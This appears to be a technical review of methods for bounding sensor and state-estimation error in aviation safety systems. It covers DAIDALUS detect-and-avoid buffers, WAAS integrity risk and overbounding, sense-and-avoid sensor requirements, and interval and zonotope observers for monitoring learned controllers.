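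The alternative also assumes that the horizontal velocity error is a fixed matrix times the position error, so a correct position would imply a correct velocity. Position and velocity errors from trackers are correlated, but seldom perfectly. The ellipse method avoids this assumption by allowing any combination of position and velocity errors within the bounds.

The probability it compares with the threshold is also easy to misread, because the theorem for this method concerns the probability of a violation at each moment, not the total probability. Suppose an intruder could violate well clear at no more than one of ten moments, with a 4% chance for each. No moment exceeds a threshold of 5%, but the total probability is 40%, which is presumably what a pilot would care about.

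In 2018 the developers planned to tune the ellipse method first and return to the Cantelli version if the ellipse method caused operational problems. The evaluations since then have used the ellipse method.

### Fixed and dynamic buffers in simulation

The usual way to allow for sensor error is a fixed buffer, which enlarges the protected region by the same amount in every encounter. The ellipse method instead uses a dynamic buffer, which changes with the tracker's current uncertainty. Abramson and colleagues compared the two in more than 80,000 simulated encounters between a slow unmanned aircraft and an intruder that only radar could detect. A model of a remote pilot chose turns based on the displayed guidance.

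The study scored the severity of losses of separation from 0% for aircraft that stay well clear to 100% for a collision, then divided the average by the average without any avoidance. With noisy radar and no buffer, this ratio was 16.2%, more than twice the value with perfect sensing. A fixed horizontal buffer, which enlarged the radius from 2,200 to 3,342 ft, reduced the ratio to 8.01%. Adding a vertical buffer, with a threshold of 4,000 ft, reduced it to 6.5%. The dynamic buffer matched this figure only at its more conservative settings, with a horizontal multiplier above 3 and a vertical one of at least 1.

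Those settings made more work for the pilot. The most conservative ones more than doubled the number of pilot actions per encounter compared with unmitigated noise. The settings also triggered recovery guidance too early. The software switches to this guidance once no available manoeuvre can keep the aircraft well clear. Abramson and colleagues wanted it to appear no more than 20 seconds before the loss of separation. With the dynamic buffer, only horizontal multipliers below 3 met this limit.

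The switch happens early because a larger protected radius rules out more directions of relative motion. For an intruder 10,000 ft away, a radius of 2,200 ft rules out directions within 12.7° of the line to the intruder, and a radius of 3,342 ft rules out those within 19.5°. When the intruder is 3,000 ft away, the ownship is already inside the larger circle, so no heading counts as clear, while the original circle still leaves some clear headings.

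Abramson and colleagues combined the three measures into one score, weighting severity ten times as heavily as each of the others. The best setting was a horizontal multiplier of 2, and the vertical multiplier hardly mattered. The researchers call the weights subjective but report that the best setting stayed the same over a wide range of weights. A second set of nearly 200,000 encounters gave almost the same result.

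The best setting for pilots therefore covers a circular position error only 86.5% of the time, and velocity error at a distance less often. A multiplier of 3 would raise position coverage to 98.9%, but the guidance already appears too early at that setting. Reaching 99.9% would take a multiplier of 3.7. For this radar and this aircraft, a designer can't make the theorem's hypotheses nearly certain to hold and also keep the guidance usable.

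The fixed buffers scored almost as well as the best dynamic buffer, and better than dynamic buffers with any other horizontal multiplier. Abramson and colleagues suggest that the fixed buffers approximated the average noise reasonably well. All the encounters used the same radar model, so a single well-chosen distance could suit most of them. A dynamic buffer should have a larger advantage when a system switches between accurate and inaccurate sensors.

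A fixed buffer can also satisfy the logic of the theorem. The horizontal buffer adds 1,142 ft. If the position error is at most 500 ft, the remaining 642 ft covers a velocity error of up to 10.7 ft/s over 60 seconds. The fixed buffer stays the same size even when the sensors are very accurate, so it still gives some protection against an intruder that turns. A dynamic buffer would shrink to almost nothing, because the tracker's covariances describe measurement error and not the intruder's intentions.

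Wu and Lee found a clearer benefit from the dynamic buffer. In over 72,000 simulated encounters with perfect sensing and a fixed buffer, aircraft lost well clear at 7.3% of the rate without avoidance. Realistic radar noise doubled that figure. With the dynamic buffer, it fell back below 10%, or to 11.2% with the largest noise the standard allows. The dynamic buffer also added a vertical margin, while their fixed buffer was only horizontal, which may explain part of the difference from the other study. The dynamic buffer caused alerts in more encounters and raised the number of manoeuvres by more than 20%. Near midair collisions were too rare in the simulations to show whether either buffer prevents more of them.

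### Missed hazards against needless alerts

Theunissen, in *Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation for Detect and Avoid Systems* (2024), measured both kinds of mistake on the standard's own test cases, 302 that require an alert and 84 that forbid one. He tested his own prototype, not DAIDALUS, and compared it with two simple rules that alert at a fixed predicted miss distance. The narrow rule sets that distance at the boundary of the hazard region, and the wide rule sets it at 1.2 nautical miles, the outer limit of the zone where the standard permits a warning. With ADS-B, an aircraft broadcasts its own measured position, while Mode C requires the ownship to estimate range and bearing from transponder replies.

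| Sensor | Method | Missed or late alerts | Early alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADS-B | Narrow rule | 11.9% | 0% | 4.8% |
| ADS-B | Wide rule | 3.6% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| ADS-B | Prototype | 0.7% | 0.7% | 4.8% |
| Mode C | Narrow rule | 10.6% | 7.9% | 27.3% |
| Mode C | Wide rule | 5.3% | 23.5% | 35.7% |
| Mode C | Prototype | 4.0% | 3.6% | 28.6% |

With accurate position data, the prototype almost eliminated missed and late alerts without adding false ones. With Mode C, more than a quarter of the cases that should not have produced an alert still did. The increase from 27.3% to 28.6% is a single test case. Theunissen concludes that some false alerts are unavoidable with this sensor, because the noise often moves a harmless encounter across the alert boundary.

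The improvement came from several measures together. Like DAIDALUS, the prototype varies the reported state within scaled standard deviations, but it also adjusts the alert distance and timing to the sensor and filters alerts over several checks. Theunissen configured and tested the prototype on the same cases, so it may do less well on new encounters.

When the possible states include both hazardous and harmless ones, the DAIDALUS theorem requires a report, but Theunissen considers the uncertainty too large for a reliable alert. He proposes waiting for better measurements, within the time that the standard allows. As with ACAS X, waiting leaves less time to turn if the estimate doesn't improve. He notes that the standard reports how the reference implementation performs on the cases that require an alert, but not how many false alerts it gives on the others.

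Waiting has a parallel in ordinary conflict detection, where a system repeats its prediction as the aircraft approach each other. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025) found that the probability of detecting a conflict falls below 50% when the intrusion is due exactly at the end of the look-ahead period. Small errors can move the predicted intrusion past the end of that period. Later checks may still detect the conflict, so the chance of missing it over a whole encounter is lower than the miss rate of a single check.

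### Releases and current use

NASA publishes the PVS proofs with the open-source code. The documentation includes ready-made configurations for the standard with and without uncertainty mitigation. NASA's *Detect and AvoID Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems*, which accompanies the code, lists version 2.0.3a, from September 2023, as the current release.

The Federal Laboratory Consortium's *Technology Transfer of Detect-and-AvoID Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems (DAIDALUS)* (2025), an award citation, reports that UPS and Raytheon have integrated a version of the software into a drone delivery system, and that the US Naval Air Systems Command has approved its use in military airspace. The citation does not specify whether these systems enable the uncertainty mitigation.

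*RTCA Detect and Avoid Phase 2* (Serres, Gill and colleagues, 2022) reports the simulations that supported the FAA's approval of the revised standard. The simulations used DAIDALUS 2.0.2, and the paper lists DAIDALUS's uncertainty mitigation under future work. Some research applications still leave out sensor error. For example, *GURU* (2026) uses DAIDALUS to guide simulated aircraft around falling debris, with perfect knowledge of every position. Adding uncertainty would require a rule for combining many possible debris paths and testing a whole manoeuvre against them.

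## Integrity risk: how sure an error bound must be in aviation

With the best settings found for DAIDALUS, a circular position error stays within its bound 86.5% of the time. Whether that is enough depends on how much risk is acceptable, and the DAIDALUS studies did not start from a figure for acceptable risk. In satellite navigation, regulators first set a limit on how often the error bound may fail during a landing, and designers then have to show that the system meets it.

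In North America, the Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS) supplies the bound. Its 38 reference stations stand at precisely surveyed positions, so they can measure the errors in GPS signals. WAAS then sends corrections to aircraft, along with bounds on the errors that remain.

### The check before a landing

The aircraft's receiver computes separate horizontal and vertical protection levels, which are bounds on its position error. It compares each with an alert limit, the largest error allowed for the landing procedure. If a protection level exceeds its limit, the receiver alerts the pilot that the procedure is unavailable. Hazardously misleading information occurs when the true error exceeds the alert limit but the receiver gives no warning. Integrity risk is the probability of this event. Continuity risk is the probability of losing the service unexpectedly during the procedure.

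The US government's *Global Positioning System Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS) Performance Standard* (2008) sets these requirements for LPV-200, a procedure that guides aircraft down to 200 ft above the touchdown point:

| Quantity | Requirement for LPV-200 |
|---|---|
| Vertical alert limit | 35 m |
| Horizontal alert limit | 40 m |
| Time to alert | 6.2 s |
| Integrity risk | 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach of 150 s |
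| Continuity risk | 8 × 10⁻⁶ in any 15 s |

Over a whole approach, the continuity figure allows an unexpected loss about once in 12,500 landings.

The protection levels define a cylinder around the estimated position, and this cylinder serves as the uncertainty set. The alert limits define a second cylinder around the same point, which is the tolerated region. The check passes if the first cylinder fits inside the second. Hazardously misleading information is a false acceptance, in which the check passes although the true position lies outside the tolerated region. If the vertical error is 2 m, the protection level is 40 m and the alert limit is between the two, the result is a false rejection.

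The cylinders share a centre, so only the size of the bound matters, and a vertical protection level of 30 m passes anywhere along the approach. A verified region, however, is fixed in the state space, so the result of a membership check also depends on where the estimate lies.

The standard's main text also defines hazardously misleading information more strictly, as any error that exceeds the protection level for longer than the time to alert. With a protection level of 26 m and a limit of 35 m, a 30 m error lasting that long meets this definition even though the landing procedure can tolerate it. A membership check needs the same distinction, because an error can exceed its bound without taking the true state out of the verified region.

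### A protection level from a standard deviation

Maliet, Mimouni and colleagues (2025), in *Wide-Sense CDF Overbounding for GNSS Integrity*, give the usual formula for a Gaussian error with standard deviation σ and allowed probability *p*:

*Protection level = K σ, where K = Φ⁻¹(1 − p/2).*

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and halving *p* allows for errors in both directions. Suppose the vertical error has a standard deviation of 5 m and the whole allowance of 2 × 10⁻⁷ goes to this error. Then K is 5.20 and the protection level is 26 m, which is below the 35 m limit. The protection level stays within the limit for standard deviations up to 6.7 m.

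This calculation treats the approach as a single chance of failure. If each of the 150 seconds gets an equal share of the allowance instead, K rises to 6.06 and the protection level to 30.3 m. The total risk then stays within the allowance however the errors are related over time. Dividing the allowed probability by 150 adds only 17% to the bound because a Gaussian tail falls so steeply. The bound grows this little only if the errors really have a Gaussian tail.

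### Covering heavier tails

Suppose an error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 m for 99.9% of the time and 3 m for the rest. Its overall standard deviation is 1.004 m, which gives a protection level of 5.2 m. The real error exceeds this level with a probability of about 8 × 10⁻⁵, roughly 400 times the allowed probability.

The usual remedy, overbounding, replaces the real distribution with a wider Gaussian that has at least as much probability beyond every distance on either side. If F is the cumulative distribution of the real error and G that of the Gaussian, the condition is:

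*F(x) ≤ G(x) for x ≤ 0, and F(x) ≥ G(x) for x ≥ 0.*

In the example, a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2.15 m is wide enough up to an error of 11.2 m, which the real error exceeds with a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁷. Further out, the Gaussian drops below the real distribution again. According to Maliet and colleagues, engineers accept this and require the condition only up to a point beyond the specified risk.

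The receiver's position error is a weighted sum of errors in its distances to the satellites, so the overbounds for those errors must still bound the total when combined. DeCleene proved in 2000 that they do if the errors are independent and each real distribution is symmetric with a single peak. Real errors often have biases or several peaks. One later method covers them with a pair of Gaussians, one shifted left and the other right. Maliet and colleagues keep one centred Gaussian for unbiased errors and multiply the protection level by a factor that covers asymmetry and extra peaks. For a K of about 5, the factor is 1.262 with 20 independent error sources and 1.446 with 40. These factors raise the 26 m protection level to 32.8 m, which still passes, and 37.6 m, which fails.

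A Gaussian wide enough to cover rare errors also exaggerates moderate ones. *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-tailed GNSS Measurement Errors* (2026) proposes a different bounding distribution because Gaussian overbounds remain too conservative for heavy-tailed errors.

The choice of data matters as much as the choice of curve. *Satellite Based Augmentation Systems (SBAS)*, a textbook chapter, compares the delay that the upper atmosphere adds to satellite signals on two successive days. On the first day, nearly every measured delay was about 8 m. On the second, during a severe disturbance, delays ranged from almost zero to more than 20 m, often at nearby places. A distribution fitted to both days could be correct on average but unsafe throughout the second day. Walter, Enge and DeCleene (2012) therefore stress in *Integrity Lessons from the WAAS Integrity Performance Panel* that the requirement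 applies to every user under all foreseeable conditions.

### Monitoring for faults

Overbounding covers ordinary errors but not equipment faults. The same chapter lists five GPS clock and orbit faults since 2008. One clock jumped by the equivalent of 20 m, and two others drifted by about a metre per minute for roughly an hour. Two satellites broadcast wrong orbits, one off by about 10 m and the other by more than 400 m. A Gaussian wide enough to cover a 400 m error would make the service useless.

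WAAS instead works from threat models, which specify the kinds of fault it must handle, their size and their likelihood. For each fault, a monitor must either detect it in time or enlarge the broadcast bound enough to cover the error it might miss. For clock and orbit errors, the monitor compares corrected measurements from the reference stations with their expected values. If the difference exceeds a threshold for two receivers at one station, WAAS declares the satellite unusable. Otherwise, it broadcasts the smallest of 14 possible error bounds that keeps the probability of an undetected fault low enough. A final monitor computes the stations' positions and checks them against their surveyed coordinates.

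The orbit corrections come from a large Kalman filter with an excellent record. Its designers have not analysed all the ways it could fail, so they treat it as untrusted and use the much simpler monitor to set the bound. A designer could treat a neural network the same way. The certified claim would then depend on the monitor, and the network's accuracy would mainly affect how often the service is available.

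### Observed errors and certified bounds

By 2008, the largest vertical error observed at WAAS's reference stations was under 12 m, so whenever a station's vertical protection level exceeded 35 m and ruled out LPV-200, the rejection was false in hindsight. Protection levels were still much larger than typical errors in the third quarter of 2024. According to the FAA's *Wide Area Augmentation System Performance Analysis Report* (2024), 95% of vertical errors at sites in the contiguous United States were below 1.0 to 1.9 m, depending on the site. Gaussian errors of this size would need a protection level of at most about 5 m, but the actual levels stayed below 21 to 33 m for 99% of the time. Even so, LPV-200 was available at least 99% of the time at every site.

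According to the 2008 standard, the error record alone would support fully automatic landings, but past statistics "are not a sufficient basis for approval". The amount of data required supports this position. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure occurs in fewer than 2 in 10 million approaches takes about 15 million independent approaches without a failure. At 150 seconds each, one site would need 71 years to collect them. Using more sites would take less time, but a single atmospheric storm affects many sites at once, so their data are not fully independent.

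### Sensor requirements for sense-and-avoid

Jamoom (2016), in *Unmanned Aircraft System Sense and Avoid Integrity and Continuity*, applies this approach to an unmanned aircraft that must stay well clear of an intruder. Jamoom fixes the allowed risk first and derives how good the sensor must be, whereas the DAIDALUS studies took the radar as given and looked for a suitable buffer.

The sensor measures the intruder's distance, azimuth (horizontal direction), elevation and closing speed. A Kalman filter turns these into an estimate of relative position and velocity, with a covariance matrix P. The system then computes three hazard quantities: the modified time to closest approach, the horizontal distance at closest approach and the predicted vertical separation. A matrix A contains the rates at which they change with position and velocity, so their covariance is approximately

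*A P Aᵀ.*

For an intruder almost straight ahead, the distance at closest approach is roughly its sideways position plus its sideways velocity times the remaining time. With 40 seconds left, uncorrelated errors with standard deviations of 20 ft in position and 1 ft/s in velocity give this distance a standard deviation of √(20² + 40²), or about 45 ft. Increasing the velocity error to 1.5 ft/s raises it to 63 ft.

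The system should alert when a time and two distances are all within DAIDALUS's default well-clear limits of 35 s, 4,000 ft and 450 ft. To allow for error, Jamoom adds *k* standard deviations to each threshold. The system misses a hazard if any of the three estimates falls beyond its enlarged threshold, so the integrity risk, the probability of missing a hazard, is at most the sum of the three tail probabilities, even if the errors are correlated. For an allowed risk of 10⁻⁶, *k* is 4.98. A second margin of 3.09 standard deviations limits the probability of false alerts to 10⁻³.

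The margins total 8.07 standard deviations. To save airspace, Jamoom limits them to 10% of each threshold, which is 400 ft for the horizontal distance. The standard deviation of that distance must therefore be below 49.6 ft. The corresponding limits for the other two quantities are 0.43 s and 5.6 ft, and the filter must meet all three at least 38.5 seconds before closest approach.

At the 49.6 ft limit, the system alerts when the estimated distance is below 4,247 ft. An intruder that will actually pass at 4,100 ft, outside the hazard region, triggers an alert about 99.8% of the time if the other two quantities are well within their thresholds. The false-alert guarantee applies only at distances of 4,400 ft or more.

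Jamoom tested a sensor that detects intruders at 8 nautical miles, with the aircraft closing at 370 knots. In encounters at equal altitude it met the requirements, and he then relaxed one characteristic at a time until it failed:

| Characteristic | Starting value | Loosest acceptable value |
|---|---|---|
| Distance error (standard deviation) | 5 ft | 1,150 ft |
| Azimuth error (standard deviation) | 0.05° | 0.11° |
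| Closing-speed error (standard deviation) | 5 ft/s | No limit found |
| Measurements per second | 1 | 0.32 |
| Detection range | 8 nautical miles | 6.4 nautical miles |

Azimuth is critical because a change of less than half a degree at 8 nautical miles moves the closest approach by 400 ft. In three dimensions, the starting sensor failed on vertical separation. It passed when the elevation error was reduced from 0.05° to 0.01°, and Jamoom calculates that a 33% vertical margin would also be enough.

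These figures are hard to meet. In the table of sensor characteristics that Jamoom uses, the best radar has an azimuth error of 0.5°, which he interprets as a standard deviation of 0.25°, more than twice the acceptable value. Cameras measure angles better but can detect intruders only at ranges of 2 to 5 nautical miles. None of the listed sensors combines the angular accuracy of the best camera with the range of a radar, as the starting sensor does.

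The numbers also depend on some debatable choices. Jamoom's introduction puts the acceptable false-alert probability at 10⁻⁵, but the analyses use 10⁻³. Using 10⁻⁵ would lower the limits on the standard deviations by about 13%. He also bounds the false-alert risk by averaging the tail probabilities for the hazard quantities. That works when the margins are equal, but in one variation he reduces the distance margin to 2.88 standard deviations and increases the time margin. If only the distance is outside its threshold, the false-alert probability can then reach 0.002, twice the 10⁻³ he allows.

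With several intruders, the system can attribute a measurement to the wrong aircraft, an error that the covariance matrix does not describe. Jamoom considers two intruders flying in the same direction at the same speed, one 1,000 ft directly above the other. At the second measurement, his upper bound on the probability of a mix-up exceeds 99.97%. Reducing the closing-speed error from 5 to 0.95 ft/s lowers the bound to 9.8 × 10⁻⁷. This error hardly matters with one intruder, but here it determines whether the system meets its requirement. Even the reduced bound would use nearly all of a 10⁻⁶ allowance.

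Jamoom leaves turning intruders and sensor faults to future work. He also assumes that successive measurement errors are independent, so a lasting azimuth bias would make the filter's computed uncertainty too small. *Measurement Error Time-Correlation Modeling for Safety-Critical Navigation* develops models of time-correlated errors in satellite navigation.

### Risk budgets for learned controllers

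A check that an input lies in the verified set usually comes with an error bound, but not the probability that the error will exceed it. Aviation starts with a total allowed risk and divides it among causes. The European Space Agency describes a fault tree that allocates the risk of a landing approach between the aircraft and the navigation signals. For a learned controller, a sound proof about the network uses none of the allowed risk, so most of it can go to measurement. One part would cover ordinary errors that exceed the bound, and another would cover undetected sensor faults. Engineers would then use operational data to test the assumptions behind each part.

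The designer also needs a continuity requirement, and how strict it must be depends on the fallback. In the hybrid ACAS Xu controller, the system just uses the stored table when an input is rejected, so frequent rejections do little harm. If the fallback is to abandon a landing, even one rejection per thousand approaches would be more than ten times the LPV-200 allowance.

Learned perception, in which a network estimates the state from camera images, makes the error part of the budget harder to justify. Satellite engineers can list the main sources of error and study each one separately. A vision network may fail on a combination of glare, worn markings and shadow that nobody thought to list, and the addition rule for overbounds does not apply because the network's error is not a weighted sum of independent parts. Engineers can overbound the network's output error directly, and statistical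 methods can bound it from samples, but without further assumptions a risk of 10⁻⁷ again requires millions of independent examples from the conditions of use.

WAAS also has antennas at surveyed positions, which reveal its errors within seconds. An aircraft landing by camera has no such reference unless it can measure its position another way. A monitor could compare the network's estimate with satellite navigation, but the guarantee would be only as tight as the error bound on satellite navigation, and it would lapse whenever the satellite signal failed.

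## Interval observers that keep the true state between guaranteed bounds

A protection level bounds a position that the receiver measures, but learned controllers often need inputs that no sensor measures. An intruder's velocity, for example, has to be estimated from a series of imperfect position readings. DAIDALUS takes its velocity bound from a tracker's covariance, which describes typical errors but doesn't limit the largest one. Set-valued estimation keeps the set of all states that fit both the readings so far and the assumed limits on sensor error and motion. If those limits hold, the true state is in this set, so a membership check can use it as the uncertainty set.

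### Predict, widen, intersect

The estimator starts with a set that contains the true state and repeats three steps:

1. Move every state in the set forward through the equations of motion.
2. Widen the result by the largest possible disturbance, such as a gust or an unexpected acceleration.
3. Keep only the states that could have produced the new reading, given the sensor's error bound.

Holzinger and Althoff (2026), in *A Comparison of Set-Based Observers for Nonlinear Systems*, trace the method to papers on linear systems by Schweppe in 1968 and by Bertsekas and Rhodes in 1971. Althoff (2021), in *Guaranteed State Estimation in CORA 2021*, says the observers of the 1960s enclosed the possible states in ellipsoids.

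Suppose a sensor reports an intruder's position along one axis to within 50 ft, and the intruder never accelerates by more than 2 ft/s². Two readings one second apart determine its average speed only to within 100 ft/s, which is nearly useless. Readings ten seconds apart determine the average to within 10 ft/s, but the current speed may differ from that average by another 10 ft/s, so the bound on the current speed is 20 ft/s. With readings 30 seconds apart, the bound grows to 33 ft/s because the possible acceleration adds more uncertainty than the sensor error. The estimator combines the constraints from all the readings, so its bound is at least as tight as the one from the best pair.

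### Two bounds for each variable

An interval observer saves computation by tracking only a lower and an upper bound for each state variable. Xiang (2021), in *Run-Time Safety Monitoring of Neural-Network-Enabled Dynamical Systems*, designed one for systems that contain a neural network. It works in continuous time and assumes exact measurements, so its guarantee does not cover sensor error. Lan (2023), in *Safety Monitoring and Alert for Neural Network-Enabled Control Systems*, added disturbances and sensor noise, and used discrete time steps:

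*x(t+1) = A x(t) + N(y(t), u(t)) + w(t)*

*y(t) = C x(t) + v(t)*

Here A describes the motion, N is the network, y is the reading, u contains other inputs such as a set speed, w is the disturbance and v is the sensor error. If w and v never exceed W and V in size, Lan's observer updates the upper bound *hi* and the lower bound *lo* as follows:

*hi(t+1) = (A − LC) hi(t) + N_hi + L y(t) + |L|V + W*

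*lo(t+1) = (A − LC) lo(t) + N_lo + L y(t) − |L|V − W*

The gain L sets how strongly each reading corrects the prediction, and N_hi and N_lo are bounds on the network's output.

Subtracting the true motion from the first equation shows that the next gap between the upper bound and the true state equals A − LC times the current gap, plus terms that cannot be negative. So if no entry of A − LC is negative, an upper bound that starts above the true state stays above it. By the same argument, a lower bound that starts below the true state stays below it. A negative entry could turn a loose bound on one variable into a bound on another that is too tight. Lan also requires every eigenvalue of A − LC to be less than 1 in magnitude, since otherwise the distance between the bounds could grow without limit. Xiang uses a separate gain for each bound and, in continuous time, needs only the off-diagonal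 entries to be non-negative.

Both designs bound the network's output layer by layer. To get a neuron's highest input, the observer multiplies positive weights by the upper bounds of the previous layer and negative weights by the lower bounds. For a neuron that computes 2*a* − 3*b*, with *a* between 1 and 2 and *b* between 0 and 1, the result lies between −1 and 4. The usual activation functions never decrease, so applying them to these bounds gives the bounds for the next layer. The calculation takes little more computation than two extra runs of the network, but it ignores how the neurons' values depend on each other, so the final interval can be much wider than the network's real range.

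In Lan's model this step is partly unnecessary. The network's input y is the same reading that the observer receives, so the observer could run the network on y and get that output exactly. Xiang does this for networks driven by measurements, and the network's size then no longer affects the choice of gains. The observer still needs output bounds for inputs it doesn't receive and for predictions several steps ahead, because the later readings don't exist yet.

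### A bound wider than the sensor's own

Suppose a state drifts by at most 1 ft per step, the sensor errs by at most 4 ft, and the gain is 0.5. If the interval's half-width is now *h*, Lan's equations give the next one as

*0.5h + 0.5 × 4 + 1.*

This settles at (1 + 0.5 × 4) / 0.5 = 6 ft, whereas the sensor alone locates the state to within 4 ft.

Part of the difference is timing, because the observer predicts the next state from the current reading. But adding 1 ft for drift to the last reading's error bound gives 5 ft, which is still tighter than the observer's 6 ft. For a gain L, the half-width settles at 4 + 1/L. That is 14 ft for a gain of 0.1 and 5 ft for a gain of 1, the largest gain that keeps 1 − L from being negative. A Kalman filter would use a small gain here to average out the noise, but averaging doesn't tighten a worst-case bound, because all the errors could have the same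 sign.

Intersecting the observer's interval with the range allowed by each new reading solves this. Suppose the observer's interval is 94 to 106 ft and the sensor reads 103 ft, which allows 99 to 107 ft. The intersection is 99 to 106 ft. One step later, drift widens this to 98 to 107 ft. If the sensor now reads 97 ft, which allows 93 to 101 ft, the intersection is 98 to 101 ft, which is 3 ft wide compared with 8 ft for the sensor alone. The result can never be wider than the sensor's own interval, and readings that err in opposite directions make it much narrower.

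### Velocity from position readings

An interval observer without intersection therefore adds little for a measured variable. It should be more useful for unmeasured variables, which have no sensor interval. But the condition that keeps the bounds in order rules out the most obvious use.

Take a state made up of position and velocity, with a sensor for position only. In the equations above, the gain multiplies C, and C has a zero in the velocity column. Whatever the gain, the velocity interval therefore carries over to the next step at full width. The gain could only add a multiple of the position interval, and the sign condition prevents that multiple from being negative. An observer of Lan's form can thus never narrow an intruder's velocity interval from position readings, although the set-valued estimator bounded the same velocity to within 20 ft/s. (This follows from the equations. Neither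 Lan nor Xiang discusses the case.)

Xiang's two-variable example leaves one variable unmeasured, but that variable decays towards a value set by the others, so its uncertainty shrinks without a sensor. This wouldn't work for a steady velocity, which doesn't decay. Xiang mentions that a change of coordinates can relax the conditions, which would mean bounding combinations of position and velocity instead of each separately.

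In the second example, adaptive cruise control, the sensors measure the car's own speed, the distance to the car in front and the relative speed. Moving both cars 100 m down the road would change none of these readings, so no observer can narrow the interval for either car's absolute position, and Xiang's convergence condition has no solution as printed. This hardly matters for safety, because the radar measures the distance between the cars directly.

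### Boxes, ellipsoids and zonotopes

A box bounds each variable separately, so it loses the relationships between them. If an intruder's velocity is higher than expected, its next position will be too, so the possible pairs of position and velocity form a slanted shape. A position reading cuts off part of the velocity range in that shape, but in a box it trims only the position interval.

Ellipsoids can slant, but intersecting an ellipsoid with a reading, or widening it for a disturbance, produces a shape that is not an ellipsoid, so the estimator has to enclose it in a larger ellipsoid. A zonotope is a centre plus line segments, called generators, each scaled by a factor between −1 and 1. When the system is linear, prediction and widening are exact for zonotopes, but intersection is not. A constrained zonotope adds equations that link the factors, which makes intersection exact as well.

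Althoff and Rath compared these shapes on a simulated car changing lanes at 15 m/s (*Comparison of Guaranteed State Estimators for Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, 2021). The model has six variables, and new readings arrive every 10 milliseconds. The table gives the interval widths for selected methods, relative to the narrowest of all the methods tested. The sensors measure yaw rate, which is how fast the car turns, but not side slip, which is the angle between where the car points and where it travels.

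| Method | Side slip | Yaw rate | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection, constrained zonotopes | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.4 ms |
| Intersection, zonotopes | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.55 ms |
| Intersection, ellipsoids | 3.2 | 293 | 1.1 ms |
| Gain only, zonotopes | 2.0 | 32 | 0.47 ms |
| Gain only, ellipsoids | 2.0 | 66 | 0.05 ms |
| Interval observer | 2.7 | 37 | 0.25 ms |

The last three methods correct the prediction with a gain, without intersecting sets. They do nearly as well as intersecting zonotopes on the unmeasured side slip, but their intervals for the measured yaw rate are more than 20 times as wide, which matches the scalar example. Intersection doesn't guarantee a good result, however. Another zonotope method that intersects gave yaw rate intervals 215 times wider than the best. The interval observer in this test can handle unmeasured variables more generally than Lan's because it propagates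 whole shapes and takes intervals only at the end.

Constrained zonotopes look best unless a membership check needs the range of a single variable. Computing that range took another 492 milliseconds per step, nearly 50 times the interval between readings, compared with 0.1 milliseconds for an ordinary zonotope. Ellipsoids produced looser bounds on most variables, even though Althoff and Rath gave them smaller starting and noise sets.

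The ranking changes for nonlinear systems, which include any encounter described by range and bearing, so a designer can't choose a shape from the linear results alone. Of the 14 methods Holzinger and Althoff tested, an ellipsoid method gave the tightest bounds on a mildly nonlinear oscillator but failed on a strongly nonlinear version. On a chain of 30 water tanks, only three methods completed all 100 steps. The tightest of the three split boxes into slices before each prediction and took 326 of the 500 milliseconds available per step.

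### Errors that stay the same

A plain error bound lets the error change sign at every reading, which was one reason the HorizontalCAS proof failed with a 5% position error. Zonotopes can describe a more realistic sensor. *Cutting Corners on Uncertainty* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026) splits the error into a constant calibration offset and a random part. All readings share one generator for the offset, and each reading adds a new generator for its random part.

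When the monitor subtracts one reading from another, the shared offset cancels. If 40 ft of the 50 ft error in the velocity example is a constant offset and only 10 ft is random, readings four or five seconds apart bound the velocity to within 9 ft/s instead of 20. Intervals cannot represent this cancellation. Finkbeiner and colleagues point out that subtracting the interval [2, 6] from itself gives [−4, 4], when the answer should be 0.

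The new generators accumulate, so the monitor has to merge some of them to limit memory use, which makes the zonotope slightly larger. *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues, 2026) tests merging methods in a monitor that checks whether a simulated robot arm could be entering a forbidden region. With the best single method, the monitor raised false alarms in about 30% of the cases that should have produced none. Switching between four methods reduced this to about 2%. These rates are measured against the unmerged zonotope, so they exclude false alarms that the sensor error itself makes unavoidable.

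In the fastest versions, small neural networks choose which of four methods to use. All four produce a zonotope that contains the original, so a bad choice can cause a false alarm but not a missed violation. The monitor missed no violations in about 700,000 events. The monitored system is a robot arm, not a learned controller, but the arrangement would suit a learned controller because the neural networks affect only precision.

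### A one-step alert for cruise control

Lan also tested cruise control, where a small network sets the following car's acceleration. Every 0.05 seconds, the observer predicts the interval for the next state. If the whole interval is inside the safe range, the next state is safe. Otherwise the system raises an alert, even though the next state may be safe and the interval just too wide.

In the simulation, the car brakes at 3 m/s² when the lowest predicted distance to the car in front falls to 5 m. It did so at about 21, 66 and 69 seconds and avoided a collision, while the same car without alerts crashed. This was mostly due to the 5 m threshold, because predicting one step ahead gains only 0.05 seconds, or 0.25 m at a closing speed of 5 m/s. Braking at 3 m/s² within 5 m removes a closing speed of at most 5.5 m/s, even if the brakes act at once and the car in front holds its speed. At higher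 closing speeds, the alert would have to use predictions from further ahead. *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (2025) computes such predictions as intervals that contain the modelled system's state at every later time.

The experiments are a weak test of the theory because Lan's car measures all six variables to within 0.001, leaving the observer nothing to infer. The published gains also violate an assumption of the proof, which splits the gain L into a positive and a negative part, both stored as non-negative numbers, and uses their sum |L| to set the margin for sensor noise. The printed parts for position are 0.5 and −0.5, which add up to zero and remove the margin. With errors of a millimetre the plots would barely change, but with a 1 m error the true position could lie outside the interval that is supposed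 to contain it. The printed optimisation problem allows the negative value because it lacks a sign constraint, and adding one would restore the proof.

### Estimates that arrive late

A set that contained the true state two seconds ago may not contain it now, so before the membership check, the system has to apply the prediction and widening steps to cover the time since the estimate was made.

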